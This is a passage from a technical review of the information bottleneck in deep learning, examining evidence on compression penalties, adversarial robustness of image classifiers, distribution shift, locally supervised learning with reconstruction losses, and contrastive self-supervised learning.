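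These results show that too much compression is harmful, but so is too much of almost any regulariser. Excessive weight decay drives all the weights towards zero, and excessive dropout leaves the network with too few working units. A peak in accuracy at a moderate setting therefore doesn't distinguish compression from other explanations for the improvement.

The amount of compression at which accuracy peaks is more informative. If superfluous information is the problem, accuracy should keep improving under stronger compression until the representation holds little more than the label. Alemi and colleagues' sweep is one of the few that can test this. Their best results came where the upper bound on I(X;Z) was 10 to 100 bits, well above the 3.3 bits in the label. Unless the bound was very loose, the network did best while still holding a lot of superfluous information, and removing more of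 it didn't help.

The third prediction suggests a way to separate the effect of compression from that of noise. With the noise level used by Kirsch and colleagues, ten independent units with a standard deviation of 1 carry about 21 bits and a hundred carry about 209, though the ratio of noise to signal is the same. If compression matters, the narrower layer should generalise better when both layers hold the same label information, whereas width should make little difference if only the noise matters. A narrow layer also limits what the network can compute, so the experiment would need a third network that reaches 21 bits in a different way, such as by rounding each unit's output to a few values.

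## Do compression penalties make models more robust?

A classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually constrain the attacker with either an L∞ limit, which caps the change to any single pixel, or an L2 limit, which caps the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ limit is 8/255 of the range from black to white. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

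Compression might make a model more robust because a representation that discards irrelevant detail can't hold much information about a slight change to the pixels. Alemi and colleagues add that VIB's noise makes it harder for small, idiosyncratic changes to pass through the bottleneck.

A low I(X;Z) doesn't guarantee robustness, because I(X;Z) is an average over the data distribution, while an attacker looks for inputs that the distribution rarely or never produces. A one-bit representation can depend on a faint texture that correlates with the label, and an attacker can flip the bit by altering that texture. As in Amjad and Geiger's two-neuron example, the IB objective doesn't control how far an input has to move before the representation changes.

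### Early results

Alemi and colleagues altered 30 ImageNet photographs that their VIB network classified correctly, trying to make the network label each one "soccer ball". The same attack succeeded every time against two networks without VIB. Against the VIB network, it failed to produce the target label in 13 cases (43%), and the average change to the image was 6.7 times as large in L2 distance as for a comparable network without the penalty. However, all 30 attacks made the VIB network misclassify the image.

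On MNIST, a similar attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network and a dropout network to 0%, while VIB networks did much better over a broad range of β. Some of this robustness remained even as β approached zero, where the penalty has practically no effect, so compression can't explain that part. Alemi and colleagues attribute it to the form of their classifier, which is approximately quadratic and so has more capacity for robustness than a linear one.

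*CEB Improves Model Robustness* reported stronger results on CIFAR-10. Fischer and Alemi compared CEB networks with an adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues, which had learned to classify adversarial examples generated during training. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss while staying within the limit. Many CEB networks beat the adversarially trained one under the L∞ attack used in its training. Under an L2 attack, the best CEB networks scored over 80%, compared with 66% for a network with no defence and 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. CEB also kept ordinary accuracy at 93.9% to 95.1%, whereas adversarial training had lowered it to 87.3%.

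Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's values, because CEB networks that used it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the L∞ attack. This suggests that compression was not the only cause of the robustness.

### Gradient obfuscation

PGD works only if the gradient shows which pixel changes would raise the loss. Gradient obfuscation means that misclassified images exist within the attacker's limit but the gradients don't lead to them.

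If a network's score for the correct class is 50 higher than its score for each of nine others, the cross-entropy is about 10⁻²¹. Single-precision arithmetic can round both this loss and its gradient to zero. A gradient-based attack then has no information about how to change the image, even if a slightly different image would fool the network.

The loss can also be so uneven that an attack gets stuck, and restarting from another random point may succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the network, robust accuracy is 90% with one attempt per image but about 0.5% with fifty independent attempts.

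According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many proposed defences turned out to rely on gradient obfuscation, and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, became a standard test in response. One of the four doesn't use gradients, which *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives as a reason why obfuscation is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack scores.

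### The re-examination

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) checked whether gradient obfuscation explained the earlier results. Alemi, who co-invented VIB, was a co-author.

They first attacked VIB on MNIST with a single gradient step, and VIB again looked far more robust than an unregularised network. But its accuracy stayed above 10% even when the attack could change every pixel by half the full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier should beat the 10% expected from guessing, and the attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

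They then used PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 0.2, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. VIB's robust accuracy fell to zero as they increased the number of restarts. At a limit of 0.1, enough restarts made VIB less robust than the unregularised network.

On CIFAR-10, some unregularised networks had higher robust accuracy against single-start PGD than the 45.8% that Madry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. A network with no defence shouldn't outperform one of the best-known defences, so this attack was too weak to measure robustness.

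Korshunova and colleagues therefore ran stronger attacks, with up to 200 steps and several restarts. Two of these replaced cross-entropy with losses that are based on differences between the network's scores and don't flatten out in the same way. Accuracy fell to zero for every unregularised network. The best CEB network scored 15.8%, but results varied widely among networks that differed only in their random seed. Plots of the cross-entropy around test images showed large flat regions, unlike the surfaces typical of adversarially trained networks.

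Korshunova and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that obfuscation probably influenced the earlier results. They call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks add any robustness over no defence. Some CEB networks did significantly better than the baseline under the strongest attack, but the researchers could not explain why results varied between seeds. Part of the variation may be due to attacks that still missed some adversarial examples.

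### A sturdy feature and a fragile one

Because obfuscation makes real networks hard to study, they also built a problem with only two input features. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, always has the label's sign, and its magnitude is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The second, x₂, has the label's sign 90% of the time, and its magnitude is at most 1. An attacker who can change a feature by 1 can always reverse the sign of x₂, but can reverse the sign of x₁ only 10% of the time.

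The sign of x₁ is a perfect one-bit representation, so a good bottleneck should ignore x₂. VIB also used x₂, and an attacker could lower its accuracy by moving only x₂ by 1 towards the wrong class.

For example, a classifier that uses such a mixture by predicting the sign of x₁ + 3x₂ is right 98.5% of the time on unaltered data but 82% after the attack on x₂. A classifier that uses only x₁ is always right in both cases.

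The exact IB objective would have correctly favoured the sign of x₁ over the mixed rule, because both output one bit but the sign of x₁ carries 1 bit of information about the label and the mixed rule about 0.89. The failure must therefore come from how VIB approximates or optimises the objective. Korshunova and colleagues list gradient descent, the approximate loss and the conflict between its two terms as possible causes, and say there may be others they don't yet understand.

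Their second problem, which Tsipras and colleagues devised, exposes a fault in the objective itself. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of a hundred other features is only weakly related to the label, with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, but the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

| One-bit representation | Information about the label | Accuracy | Accuracy after shifting every feature by 0.6 |
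|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the single strong feature | 0.71 bits | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 0.99 bits | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both representations carry one bit about the input, so the IB objective prefers the fragile one at every β. In the experiment, VIB was more robust than a linear classifier, but only when its predictions averaged over the noise in the representation. The advantage disappeared when the decoder read the mean instead, which suggests that the noise mattered more than which features the encoder had kept. (Korshunova and colleagues note that an attack this large may also change the true label.)

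### Causal and kernel bottlenecks

Later researchers tried to improve the penalty. Hua, Yan and colleagues argue in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) that VIB doesn't separate robust features, such as the shape of a dog, from features that merely accompany them, such as the grass behind it. They keep the VIB loss, add noise to an inner layer, and penalise the network if its response per unit of noise differs between draws.

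On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, their method reached 28.7% accuracy with a small network, compared with 18.6% for VIB and 0% for no defence. This supports the view that a bottleneck provides some real robustness. Their MNIST results are less convincing because they report 41.8% accuracy for VIB under PGD with a perturbation limit of 50/255, while Korshunova and colleagues had reduced VIB's accuracy to zero at almost exactly that limit with more restarts.

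Hua and colleagues knew of that work and ran several checks for obfuscation. One check compared a black-box attack, made without the network's own gradients, with an attack that uses them. If the gradients are not obfuscated, the black-box attack should do less damage. Plain VIB failed this check under the single-step attack on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 39.4% against the black-box version and 41.9% against the version that used its gradients. The causal version passed, but under PGD the difference was only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

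A convincing evaluation also needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Hua and colleagues report a test they call adaptive, but it is a standard 20-step attack, and they describe no changes to account for their noise or causal penalty.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, pre-train vision transformers to reconstruct an original image from an adversarial version with most of its patches hidden. They penalise the representation's dependence on the adversarial input, measured with HSIC, the kernel-based substitute for mutual information. They argue that the penalty mainly removes information about the attacker's changes, because the reconstruction loss rewards information about the original image.

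After adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a small transformer was 46.3% accurate under PGD attack without the penalty and 47.6% with it. The penalty also raised ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points. Making the penalty weight a hundred times larger reduced robust accuracy to 43.2%. Without adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy was below 1%, so the penalty can add to adversarial training but can't replace it.

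Xu and colleagues designed attacks against their own defence. One was also designed to increase the dependence that the penalty reduces, but it lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points more than ordinary PGD did. Another targeted the inner features directly and did less damage than PGD.

The most recent of these methods also depends on adversarial training. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) train a student network on adversarial examples while it imitates a robust teacher and a second teacher trained on ordinary images. The term they call compression is the squared difference between the student's features and a teacher's, so any compression depends on the teacher, as it does with other distillation losses.

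The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. The networks differ in architecture, and Korshunova and colleagues used parts of AutoAttack plus one other attack.

| Method | Trained on adversarial examples? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | No | 0% |
| Best CEB network, Korshunova and colleagues | No | 15.8% |
| VIB, Hua and colleagues, three architectures | No | 18.6–26.6% |
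| Causal bottleneck, Hua and colleagues, three architectures | No | 28.7–34.7% |
| Distillation from two teachers, Takahashi and colleagues | Yes | 51.4–51.9% |
| Pre-training with an HSIC penalty, Xu and colleagues, best result | Yes | 53.2% |

### Can compression make a network more fragile?

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested compression penalties designed to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in a network's training set. MID adds a bottleneck layer with a mutual-information penalty. BiDO penalises dependence between the input and inner layers, measured by HSIC, while rewarding the inner layers' dependence on the label. Neither method uses adversarial training.

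Under AutoAttack at the usual limit, robust accuracy was practically zero with or without these penalties, so Torp and colleagues repeated the attacks with much smaller changes. At a limit of 0.0005, about a sixtieth of the usual one, models trained with BiDO or MID were less robust than undefended models in all four combinations of dataset and architecture. With the larger network on the FaceScrub dataset, for example, robust accuracy was 89.9% with no defence, 84.7% with BiDO and 77.0% with MID. At a limit of 0.0025 the results were mixed, and models trained with MID were more robust than undefended models on one dataset but not on the other.

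They attribute this to these defences shifting a network towards features that predict the label well but that tiny changes can destroy. The hundred weak features in the toy problem are of this kind. But compression can't be the cause for BiDO, because at its default setting the measured HSIC between input and representation was slightly higher than with no defence.

Measured compression was also a poor guide to robustness in an MNIST experiment by Westphal and colleagues, who trained networks under single-step attacks of three strengths. The strongest attack badly hindered learning, but the ordinary compression term was nearly the same at all three strengths.

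### Shifts in the data

A model can also fail because new data come from a different camera, season or place. Nobody chooses these changes to fool a particular network, and the tests don't use gradients, so gradient obfuscation cannot inflate the results.

The evidence for compression is better here. Fischer compared CEB networks with strong compression (κ = 1) and very weak compression (κ ≈ 0.007). On the CIFAR-10 test set, they scored 97.5% and 97.1%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected to resemble the original, they scored 93.6% and 91.9%. The advantage of strong compression grew from 0.4 to 1.7 points, but the newer set has only about 2,000 images, so 1.7 points is about 34 images.

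Fischer and Alemi made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and added noise. As a percentage of a baseline network's error, the average error was 61.2% with weak compression and 52.0% with strong compression. Both networks had trained on images with altered brightness and contrast, which are two of the 15 corruptions. Fischer and Alemi also trained 86 networks on ImageNet and chose the compression strength by accuracy on unaltered images. The chosen CEB networks still did better than ordinary ones on corrupted images and on naturally confusing photographs.

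The two CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same amount of injected noise, so the presence of noise alone doesn't explain the difference. But the noise matters less when the penalty is weak, and neither study tested noise at a fixed relative strength without the penalty.

In theory, compression should help with some invariant learning problems. Invariant learning looks for a representation on which the same classifier works best in several training environments, in the hope that it will also work in new ones. Ahuja and colleagues proved in 2021 that this requirement is not enough to ensure success in new environments for some linear classification problems in which the stable features fully determine the label. They also proved that adding an IB constraint can fix this if the shifts between environments are suitably restricted.

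Suppose an animal's shape s is +1 or −1 and determines the label. The background b is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with the shape 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. The representation Z = s + 0.5b always has the same sign as s, so one classifier is perfect in both environments and Z satisfies the invariance requirement. In a new environment where b can reach −3, an animal with s = +1 gets Z = −0.5 and the wrong label. Compression can prevent this error by favoring s alone, which predicts the label equally well in the original environments with less information about the input. In the first environment, s carries 1 bit about the input, while Z carries 1.469 bits, of which 0.469 are superfluous.

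The penalty can remove the background b only because b and the shape s sometimes indicate different labels. If they indicated the same label in every training example, b alone would also carry exactly one bit about the label, and the IB objective would score b and s equally.

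## Why do auxiliary losses that keep more of the input also help?

A reconstruction loss works against compression because it trains the encoder to keep any information that helps a decoder rebuild the input from the representation. According to the fourth prediction, such a loss should not help a network whose representation already contains all the information about the label. Yet several groups report that it improves accuracy, and some cite the information bottleneck to justify it.

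### Training a network in separate parts

The most detailed case comes from an attempt to save memory. End-to-end training sends an error signal from the final loss back through every layer, so the computer has to store every layer's values until the signal has passed. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) instead divided a network into parts and trained each part on its own loss. No error signal crosses between parts, so the computer only needs to store one part's values at a time.

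The simplest way to train the parts of a network separately is to attach a linear classifier to the end of each part and train that part on cross-entropy. A 32-layer residual network (ResNet-32) had a test error on CIFAR-10 of 7.37% when trained end to end, 10.30% when trained as two separate parts, and 24.59% when trained as 16.

A linear classifier using features from the early parts of the divided network did much better than one at the same depth in the end-to-end network. But the later parts added little, and the end-to-end network eventually overtook the divided one.

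Wang and colleagues then estimated how much information each layer retained about the input and the label. In the end-to-end network, label information stayed level across layers while input information gradually fell, much as Tishby and Zaslavsky described. In the divided network, both fell within the first few parts. Wang and colleagues conclude that each early part keeps what its own small classifier can use and discards information that later layers need to predict the label.

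Their remedy is a loss called InfoPro, short for information propagation. Every part except the last, which trains on the ordinary loss, minimises

−λ₁·I(X;Z) − λ₂·I(Z;Y).

In practice this is a reconstruction error with weight λ₁ plus a classification loss with weight λ₂. Wang and colleagues derive it from a loss that also penalises nuisances, meaning things that affect the image but are unrelated to the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. They describe InfoPro as gradually discarding such information. But splitting I(X;Z) into its label part and its superfluous part turns the loss into

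−(λ₁ + λ₂)·I(Z;Y) − λ₁·I(X;Z|Y),

which rewards superfluous information whenever λ₁ is positive. InfoPro favours label information only by giving it a larger weight, and this makes a difference only if a part can't keep everything.

### How much does reconstruction contribute?

The table gives the test error of the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Loss for each part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 8 parts | 16 parts |
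|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, linear classifier | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Cross-entropy, larger classifier (DGL) | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
| The same plus reconstruction (InfoPro) | 8.13% | 8.64% | 11.40% | 14.23% |
| InfoPro with a contrastive label loss | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

With 16 parts, the error fell by 11.8 points from the top row to the bottom one, but 8.4 of those points came from using a larger classifier, not from reconstruction. InfoPro replaces the linear classifier with a small network of one convolutional and two fully connected layers. Wang and colleagues also ran an earlier method, decoupled greedy learning (DGL), with the same small network. DGL amounts to InfoPro with λ₁ = 0, so its result shows the effect of the larger classifier without reconstruction.

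The fair comparison for reconstruction is between 16.21% and 14.23%, a gain of 2.0 points. The further drop to 12.75% comes from changing the label loss to one that pulls together the representations of images in the same class. With four or eight parts, reconstruction gained 2.8 points, and with two parts 0.6. (InfoPro also had an extra weight to tune.)

An ablation of the contrastive version with eight parts supports the same conclusion. The error was 21.19% with neither the decoder nor the larger label network, 14.13% or 15.82% with just one of them, and 11.13% with both. Adding the decoder to the larger label network therefore reduced the error by at least 3 percentage points.

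The gain was much smaller for a DenseNet, at most 0.4 points. DenseNet layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, so the architecture itself carries information forward. This may be why reconstruction helped less.

Wang and colleagues also varied the two weights in the first and third parts of a four-part network. The first part did best with a small λ₂, which puts less emphasis on the label, while the third did better with a larger one. Accuracy dropped considerably as λ₁ approached zero. Keeping information about the input therefore seems to matter most in the early layers.

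The information estimates are much rougher than these error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate I(X;Z) as one minus the average pixel loss of a two-layer decoder trained for ten passes through the data, and I(Z;Y) as the test accuracy of a new ResNet-32 trained on the layer's output. They write that they care about comparisons between networks rather than exact values.

Even so, a small detail that decides the label may hardly affect the average pixel loss, and label information that is hard to decode will not raise the test accuracy. The information that a realistic network could extract fell, but in a noise-free network the exact I(Z;Y) may not have. This extractable information is closer to the usable information of Dubois and colleagues than to mutual information.

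### Does InfoPro refute minimality?

These results may mean that superfluous information is useful in itself, and that discarding it, as the principle prescribes, is a mistake. Another possibility is that reconstruction preserves label information that the early parts of the network would otherwise lose. Sufficiency requires keeping that information, and on this reading the superfluous information is kept only as a side effect.

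A variant of the three-bit example shows how the protection could work. Let the label be whether the first two of three fair bits differ. Suppose the first part of the network can only pass bits on or drop them, and its local classifier is linear. Under cross-entropy, the best this classifier can do is give each label a probability of one half, so dropping either bit doesn't raise the lowest label loss it can reach. A later part could always get the label right by comparing the two bits, but only if it receives both.

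A reconstruction loss rewards the first part for passing on all three bits. For any β below 0.5, the IB objective also favors keeping the first two bits, which scores −1 + 2β, over outputting a constant, which scores 0. But the IB objective favors dropping the third bit, which the reconstruction loss keeps only because it doesn't distinguish between bits that matter and bits that don't.

If superfluous information is useful in itself, reconstruction should help at any depth, even in a network trained end to end, and reconstructing the background of an image should help as much as reconstructing the object. If reconstruction instead helps by protecting label information, the benefit should be largest in the early parts of the network, usable label information should increase, and the benefit should disappear when something else protects that information.

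Most of the evidence favours protection. The pattern of the weights fits it, and by Wang and colleagues' measure, InfoPro's middle layers kept more label information than DGL's. The best evidence comes from a method that doesn't use reconstruction. *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains each part on cross-entropy alone, but builds its classifier by copying the design of a few of the layers that follow it in the main network. The local loss then rewards features that such layers can use. A ResNet-32 trained this way in 16 parts reached 93.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.73% for end-to-end training. In the three-bit variant, this is like giving the first part a classifier that can compare two bits. The label loss then rewards keeping those two bits but not the third.

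Ma and colleagues also reran the older methods on a ResNet-110 split into 55 parts. InfoPro beat DGL on CIFAR-10 (87.0% accuracy against 85.7%) but lost on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (92.3% against 95.1%), and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs (70.6% against 72.3%). In these runs each method used its own local classifier design, so InfoPro's lower scores don't show that reconstruction did harm. The results suggest that the design of the local classifier matters at least as much as reconstruction.

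InfoPro, like BiLoc, is therefore not a clear exception to the fourth prediction. Supervised autoencoders are a cleaner test because they add a reconstruction loss to a network trained end to end.

### Clues that are redundant until the data change

Information can also be superfluous on the training data and become useful later. *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features* (Xie and Li, 2024) gives an example with six training cases, three true and three false, and four numerical features. The sum of the first two features is 2 in every true case and 3 in every false one, so it predicts the label perfectly. The third feature is a weaker clue, which alone provides 0.46 bits of information about the label. Keeping it alongside the sum adds no information about the label and 0.46 superfluous bits, so the IB objective drops it.

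In a new case, the sum is 4. A model that kept only the sum can't make a reliable prediction because it wasn't trained on any case with this value. The third feature has a value that occurred only in true cases, and the fourth is also evidence for "true".

Xie and Li try to make a network learn such spare clues. They first train half of the representation in the usual way, with a VIB penalty. They then erase the 5% of each input's image patches or words that have the largest loss gradients. The second half learns to predict the same label, with an added penalty on any difference between its values for the original and the erased input. This penalty discourages it from relying on the clues that the first half already uses. The final prediction averages the outputs of both halves.

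| Training data | No penalty | VIB | Supplemental features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 film reviews (IMDB) | 66.6% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| 1,000 film reviews (IMDB) | 88.7% | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| 1,000 images (CIFAR-10) | 48.9% | 49.9% | 52.8% |
| 50,000 images (CIFAR-10) | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

The advantage is large when data are scarce and almost disappears with the full image dataset. Xie and Li also trained models on Yelp reviews, froze them, and fitted a new linear classifier for each of seven other review datasets. Supplemental features gave the highest accuracy on all seven, while VIB did worse than the ordinary model on three. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the ordinary model scored 86.5%, VIB 83.9% and supplemental features 88.2%.

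Xie and Li present their method as an alternative to compressing the input, but in their ablation with 50 film reviews, compression seems to have helped more than their new penalty, which keeps the two halves apart. Removing the VIB penalties lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 71.3%, while removing the new penalty lowered it only to 73.6%, although results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. On CIFAR-10, removing the VIB penalties made no consistent difference. Their evidence that the model uses more of its input is indirect, because they show that its loss gradients are spread over more pixels, which doesn't measure I(X;Z).

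In the earlier animal example, the redundant clue (the background) misled the classifier. Here, the redundant clue gives the right answer when the main one fails. The IB objective, computed on the training data, discards the redundant clue in both cases. The training data don't show which redundant clues will still hold when the data change, so an engineer has to rely on other knowledge or try both keeping and discarding them.

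### A second view in place of the label

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, usually to prepare it for tasks that come later. In contrastive learning, the training program makes two views of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it in two ways. The network learns to match each view with its partner among views of other images. With K candidates, the usual loss, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the information that the two views share:

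I(X₁;X₂) ≥ log K − L.

The second view does the job of the label. If Z₁ is the representation of the first view, then

I(X₁;Z₁) = I(Z₁;X₂) + I(X₁;Z₁|X₂),

which is the accounting identity from the supervised case with X₂ in place of Y.

Whether an encoder can safely discard the superfluous part, I(X₁;Z₁|X₂), depends on what *To Compress or Not to Compress* calls the multi-view assumption, which it traces to a 2008 paper by Sridharan and Kakade. The assumption is that either view alone holds nearly all the label information, so that the other adds at most a small amount ε:

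I(Y;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Y;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε.

If this is true, an encoder can keep everything the views share, drop the rest, and lose at most ε bits of information about a label that wasn't used in training. If the views share nothing except the label, the method reduces to the supervised information bottleneck. If the views are identical, no information counts as superfluous, and the method becomes InfoMax, Linsker's 1988 principle of keeping as much information about the input as possible.

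Most contrastive losses contain no compression term, but the review argues that they compress anyway. One way to make Z₁ easy to predict from the other view is to make it simpler.

### How much should two views share?

Engineers control what the network discards by choosing the views. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) proposes the InfoMin principle, under which the views should share as little information as possible while each keeps all the information about the label. Sharing less than this leaves the representation missing label information, while sharing more adds irrelevant detail that may hurt generalisation.

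One test used pairs of 64-pixel patches cut from large photographs at varying distances from each other. Patches that are farther apart share less information. Accuracy on two image datasets rose as the offset grew to 128 pixels, then fell. Varying the strength of cropping and colour changes produced similar peaks on ImageNet. With stronger alterations chosen on this principle, a ResNet-50 reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, an earlier contrastive method.

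In another experiment, Tian and colleagues used videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph. They controlled whether the views shared the digit, its position or the background, then used the frozen representation for three tasks. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives an error of 90%.

| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
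| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

The best view depends on the task. The last row also shows that a loss meant to keep more of the input can fail to do so. When the views shared all three factors, the representation held usable information about the background but almost none about the digit. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background serves as a shortcut. If the background is enough to identify the right partner, also learning the digit hardly lowers the loss.

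They also tried to learn good views automatically, by training a network to recolour images so that the colour channels shared less information. Without labels, this usually removed too much, and results varied greatly from run to run. On STL-10, the label-free method reached 82.4% accuracy when it started from RGB images, about the same as the 81.5% for unmodified colours. When 5,000 labels told the network what to preserve, accuracy rose to 86.0%. When the network used the labels but was not trained to reduce shared information, accuracy was 79.9%. This is good evidence that compression helps when the task is known, and it shows how much the method depends on knowing it.

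### More information can give worse representations

The contrastive loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, so InfoMax might explain why contrastive learning succeeds. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation on MNIST in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They treated the top and bottom halves of each digit as two views, trained encoders to raise the bound, and then fitted a linear classifier to the representation of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half reaches about 85% accuracy.

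Their first encoders were invertible by design, so the exact information shared by the two representations was the same for any weights, yet accuracy improved during training. They also trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification hard. Its output gave lower accuracy than raw pixels, although both contained the same amount of information.

Next they varied the critic, the function that scores whether two halves belong together. A more flexible critic allows a tighter bound. With a small neural network as the critic, one of the two bounds they tested reached its highest value, but the representation barely beat raw pixels. A much simpler critic gave a looser bound and a better representation. In another comparison, they trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected encoder to the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better classification, although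 both reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

These losses may not keep more information. When Tschannen and colleagues started with an encoder that copied its input almost exactly, training weakened part of the signal, making the encoder steadily harder to invert. The bounds are also poor estimates of the amount of information. With 128 candidates, InfoNCE cannot exceed 7 bits, however much information the views share. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) found in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that existing lower bounds become strongly biased or highly variable when the mutual information is large.

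Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the losses work by changing the distances between representations. With a simple critic, InfoNCE is equivalent to an older metric learning loss that trains the network to place matching examples closer together than mismatched ones. This resembles the clustering that explained apparent compression in supervised networks. Because contrastive learning may help for this reason, its good results are weak evidence for keeping more of the input. VIB's results are similarly weak evidence for discarding it.

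### What counts as irrelevant depends on Y

The multi-view assumption fails when a later task needs something that only one view contains. The pictures and sound of a video may share enough to identify a barking dog but not enough to track its movements. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) finds that contrastive learning produces approximately the minimal sufficient representation for predicting the other view, which is not sufficient for such tasks. The paper proposes adding a reward for I(X;Z). *To Compress or Not to Compress* reports that this reward improved three self-supervised methods on classification, object detection and segmentation.

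*Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) tries another remedy, using more than two views, which together may hold more information about what the tasks require. In *Masked Reconstruction Contrastive Learning with Information Bottleneck Principle*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2022) hide patches of each view and train the network to reconstruct the image as well as match the views. They argue that hiding patches removes redundant information, and that reconstruction counters what they call "discriminative information overfitting", in which the network learns only what distinguishes one image from another. They report better results on several tasks, but they use the information bottleneck to justify both removing information and restoring it.

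The two steps are consistent if Y is not a single label. In the original three-bit example at β = 0.5, suppose an engineer trains the encoder before knowing which bit a user will ask for. A full copy of the input is the same representation, with the same I(X;Z), whichever Y is used to score it. It scores +0.5 if Y is the first bit, because the other two bits are superfluous, but −1.5, the best possible score, if Y is all three bits, because none are superfluous.

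There are intermediate choices too. The review describes a 2021 analysis by Dubois and colleagues of all tasks whose answers stay the same under certain changes to the input, such as altering an image's style. The smallest representation that suffices for all these tasks keeps everything about the input except what those changes can alter. If no task depends on the third bit, for example, the ideal representation is the first two bits. But someone has to decide which changes never matter, and the review notes that this gets harder as developers use one model for more tasks. It calls separating relevant from irrelevant information without the multi-view assumption one of the field's most significant challenges.

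Since I(X;Z|Y) depends on Y, a researcher who chooses Y after seeing the results can describe almost any successful loss as an information bottleneck. They can say that Y included more than the label if reconstruction helps, or that the extra information was superfluous if it doesn't. To test the principle, a researcher has to specify before training which tasks Y covers, which data they will come from, and which decoder will read the representation. The decoder matters because, in InfoPro, early parts of the network lost information that their own classifiers couldn't use but later layers could.

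## What other explanations account for the benefit of auxiliary losses?

A reconstruction loss can also help a network that is trained end to end. *Supervised Autoencoders* (Le, Patterson and White, 2018) trained networks to predict the label and reconstruct the input from the same hidden layers. In its experiments, adding the reconstruction loss never made a network perform worse than one trained without it, and sometimes improved generalisation significantly. The paper explains this without the information bottleneck. Its explanation is one of several alternatives, each of which makes a different prediction from the principle in some case that could be tested.

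### Stability

A training method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting network. If a replacement can change the loss on any input by at most s, the expected generalisation gap is also at most s. Le and colleagues proved that a reconstruction loss makes linear networks stable in this sense.

Many encoders can fit the same labels, and changing a few training examples can change which one training finds. A reconstruction loss rules out the encoders that lose too much of the input. It also provides more training signal, since a CIFAR-10 image has one label but 3,072 pixel values.

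This contradicts the fourth prediction. On the stability account, reconstruction can help even a representation that already holds all the label information, because encoding the extra bits makes the encoder depend less on the training labels. The two views are compatible under the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, where a more stable encoder should lower I(φ;S) even if I(X;Z|Y) rises.

Reconstruction can also lead a small encoder to learn the wrong features. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) compared two auxiliary losses in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and estimates how much reward will follow each situation. One loss trains the encoder to predict the next observation, and the other, called latent self-prediction, trains it to predict its own output at the next step. For linear networks, they proved that observation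 prediction can make a perfect reward estimate impossible if the features that determine the reward are not the ones that matter most for predicting observations. With self-prediction, a perfect estimate remains possible.

In tests on five small video games, self-prediction was a better auxiliary loss than reconstruction in three. When the auxiliary losses trained the encoder alone, reconstruction did much better than self-prediction, which sometimes learned nothing useful.

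### Sharing the cost of a representation

Another account starts from the number of examples a network needs. Suppose T tasks share an encoder with b weights, and each task has its own output head with a weights. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, showed that the number of examples needed per task then grows roughly as

a + b/T.

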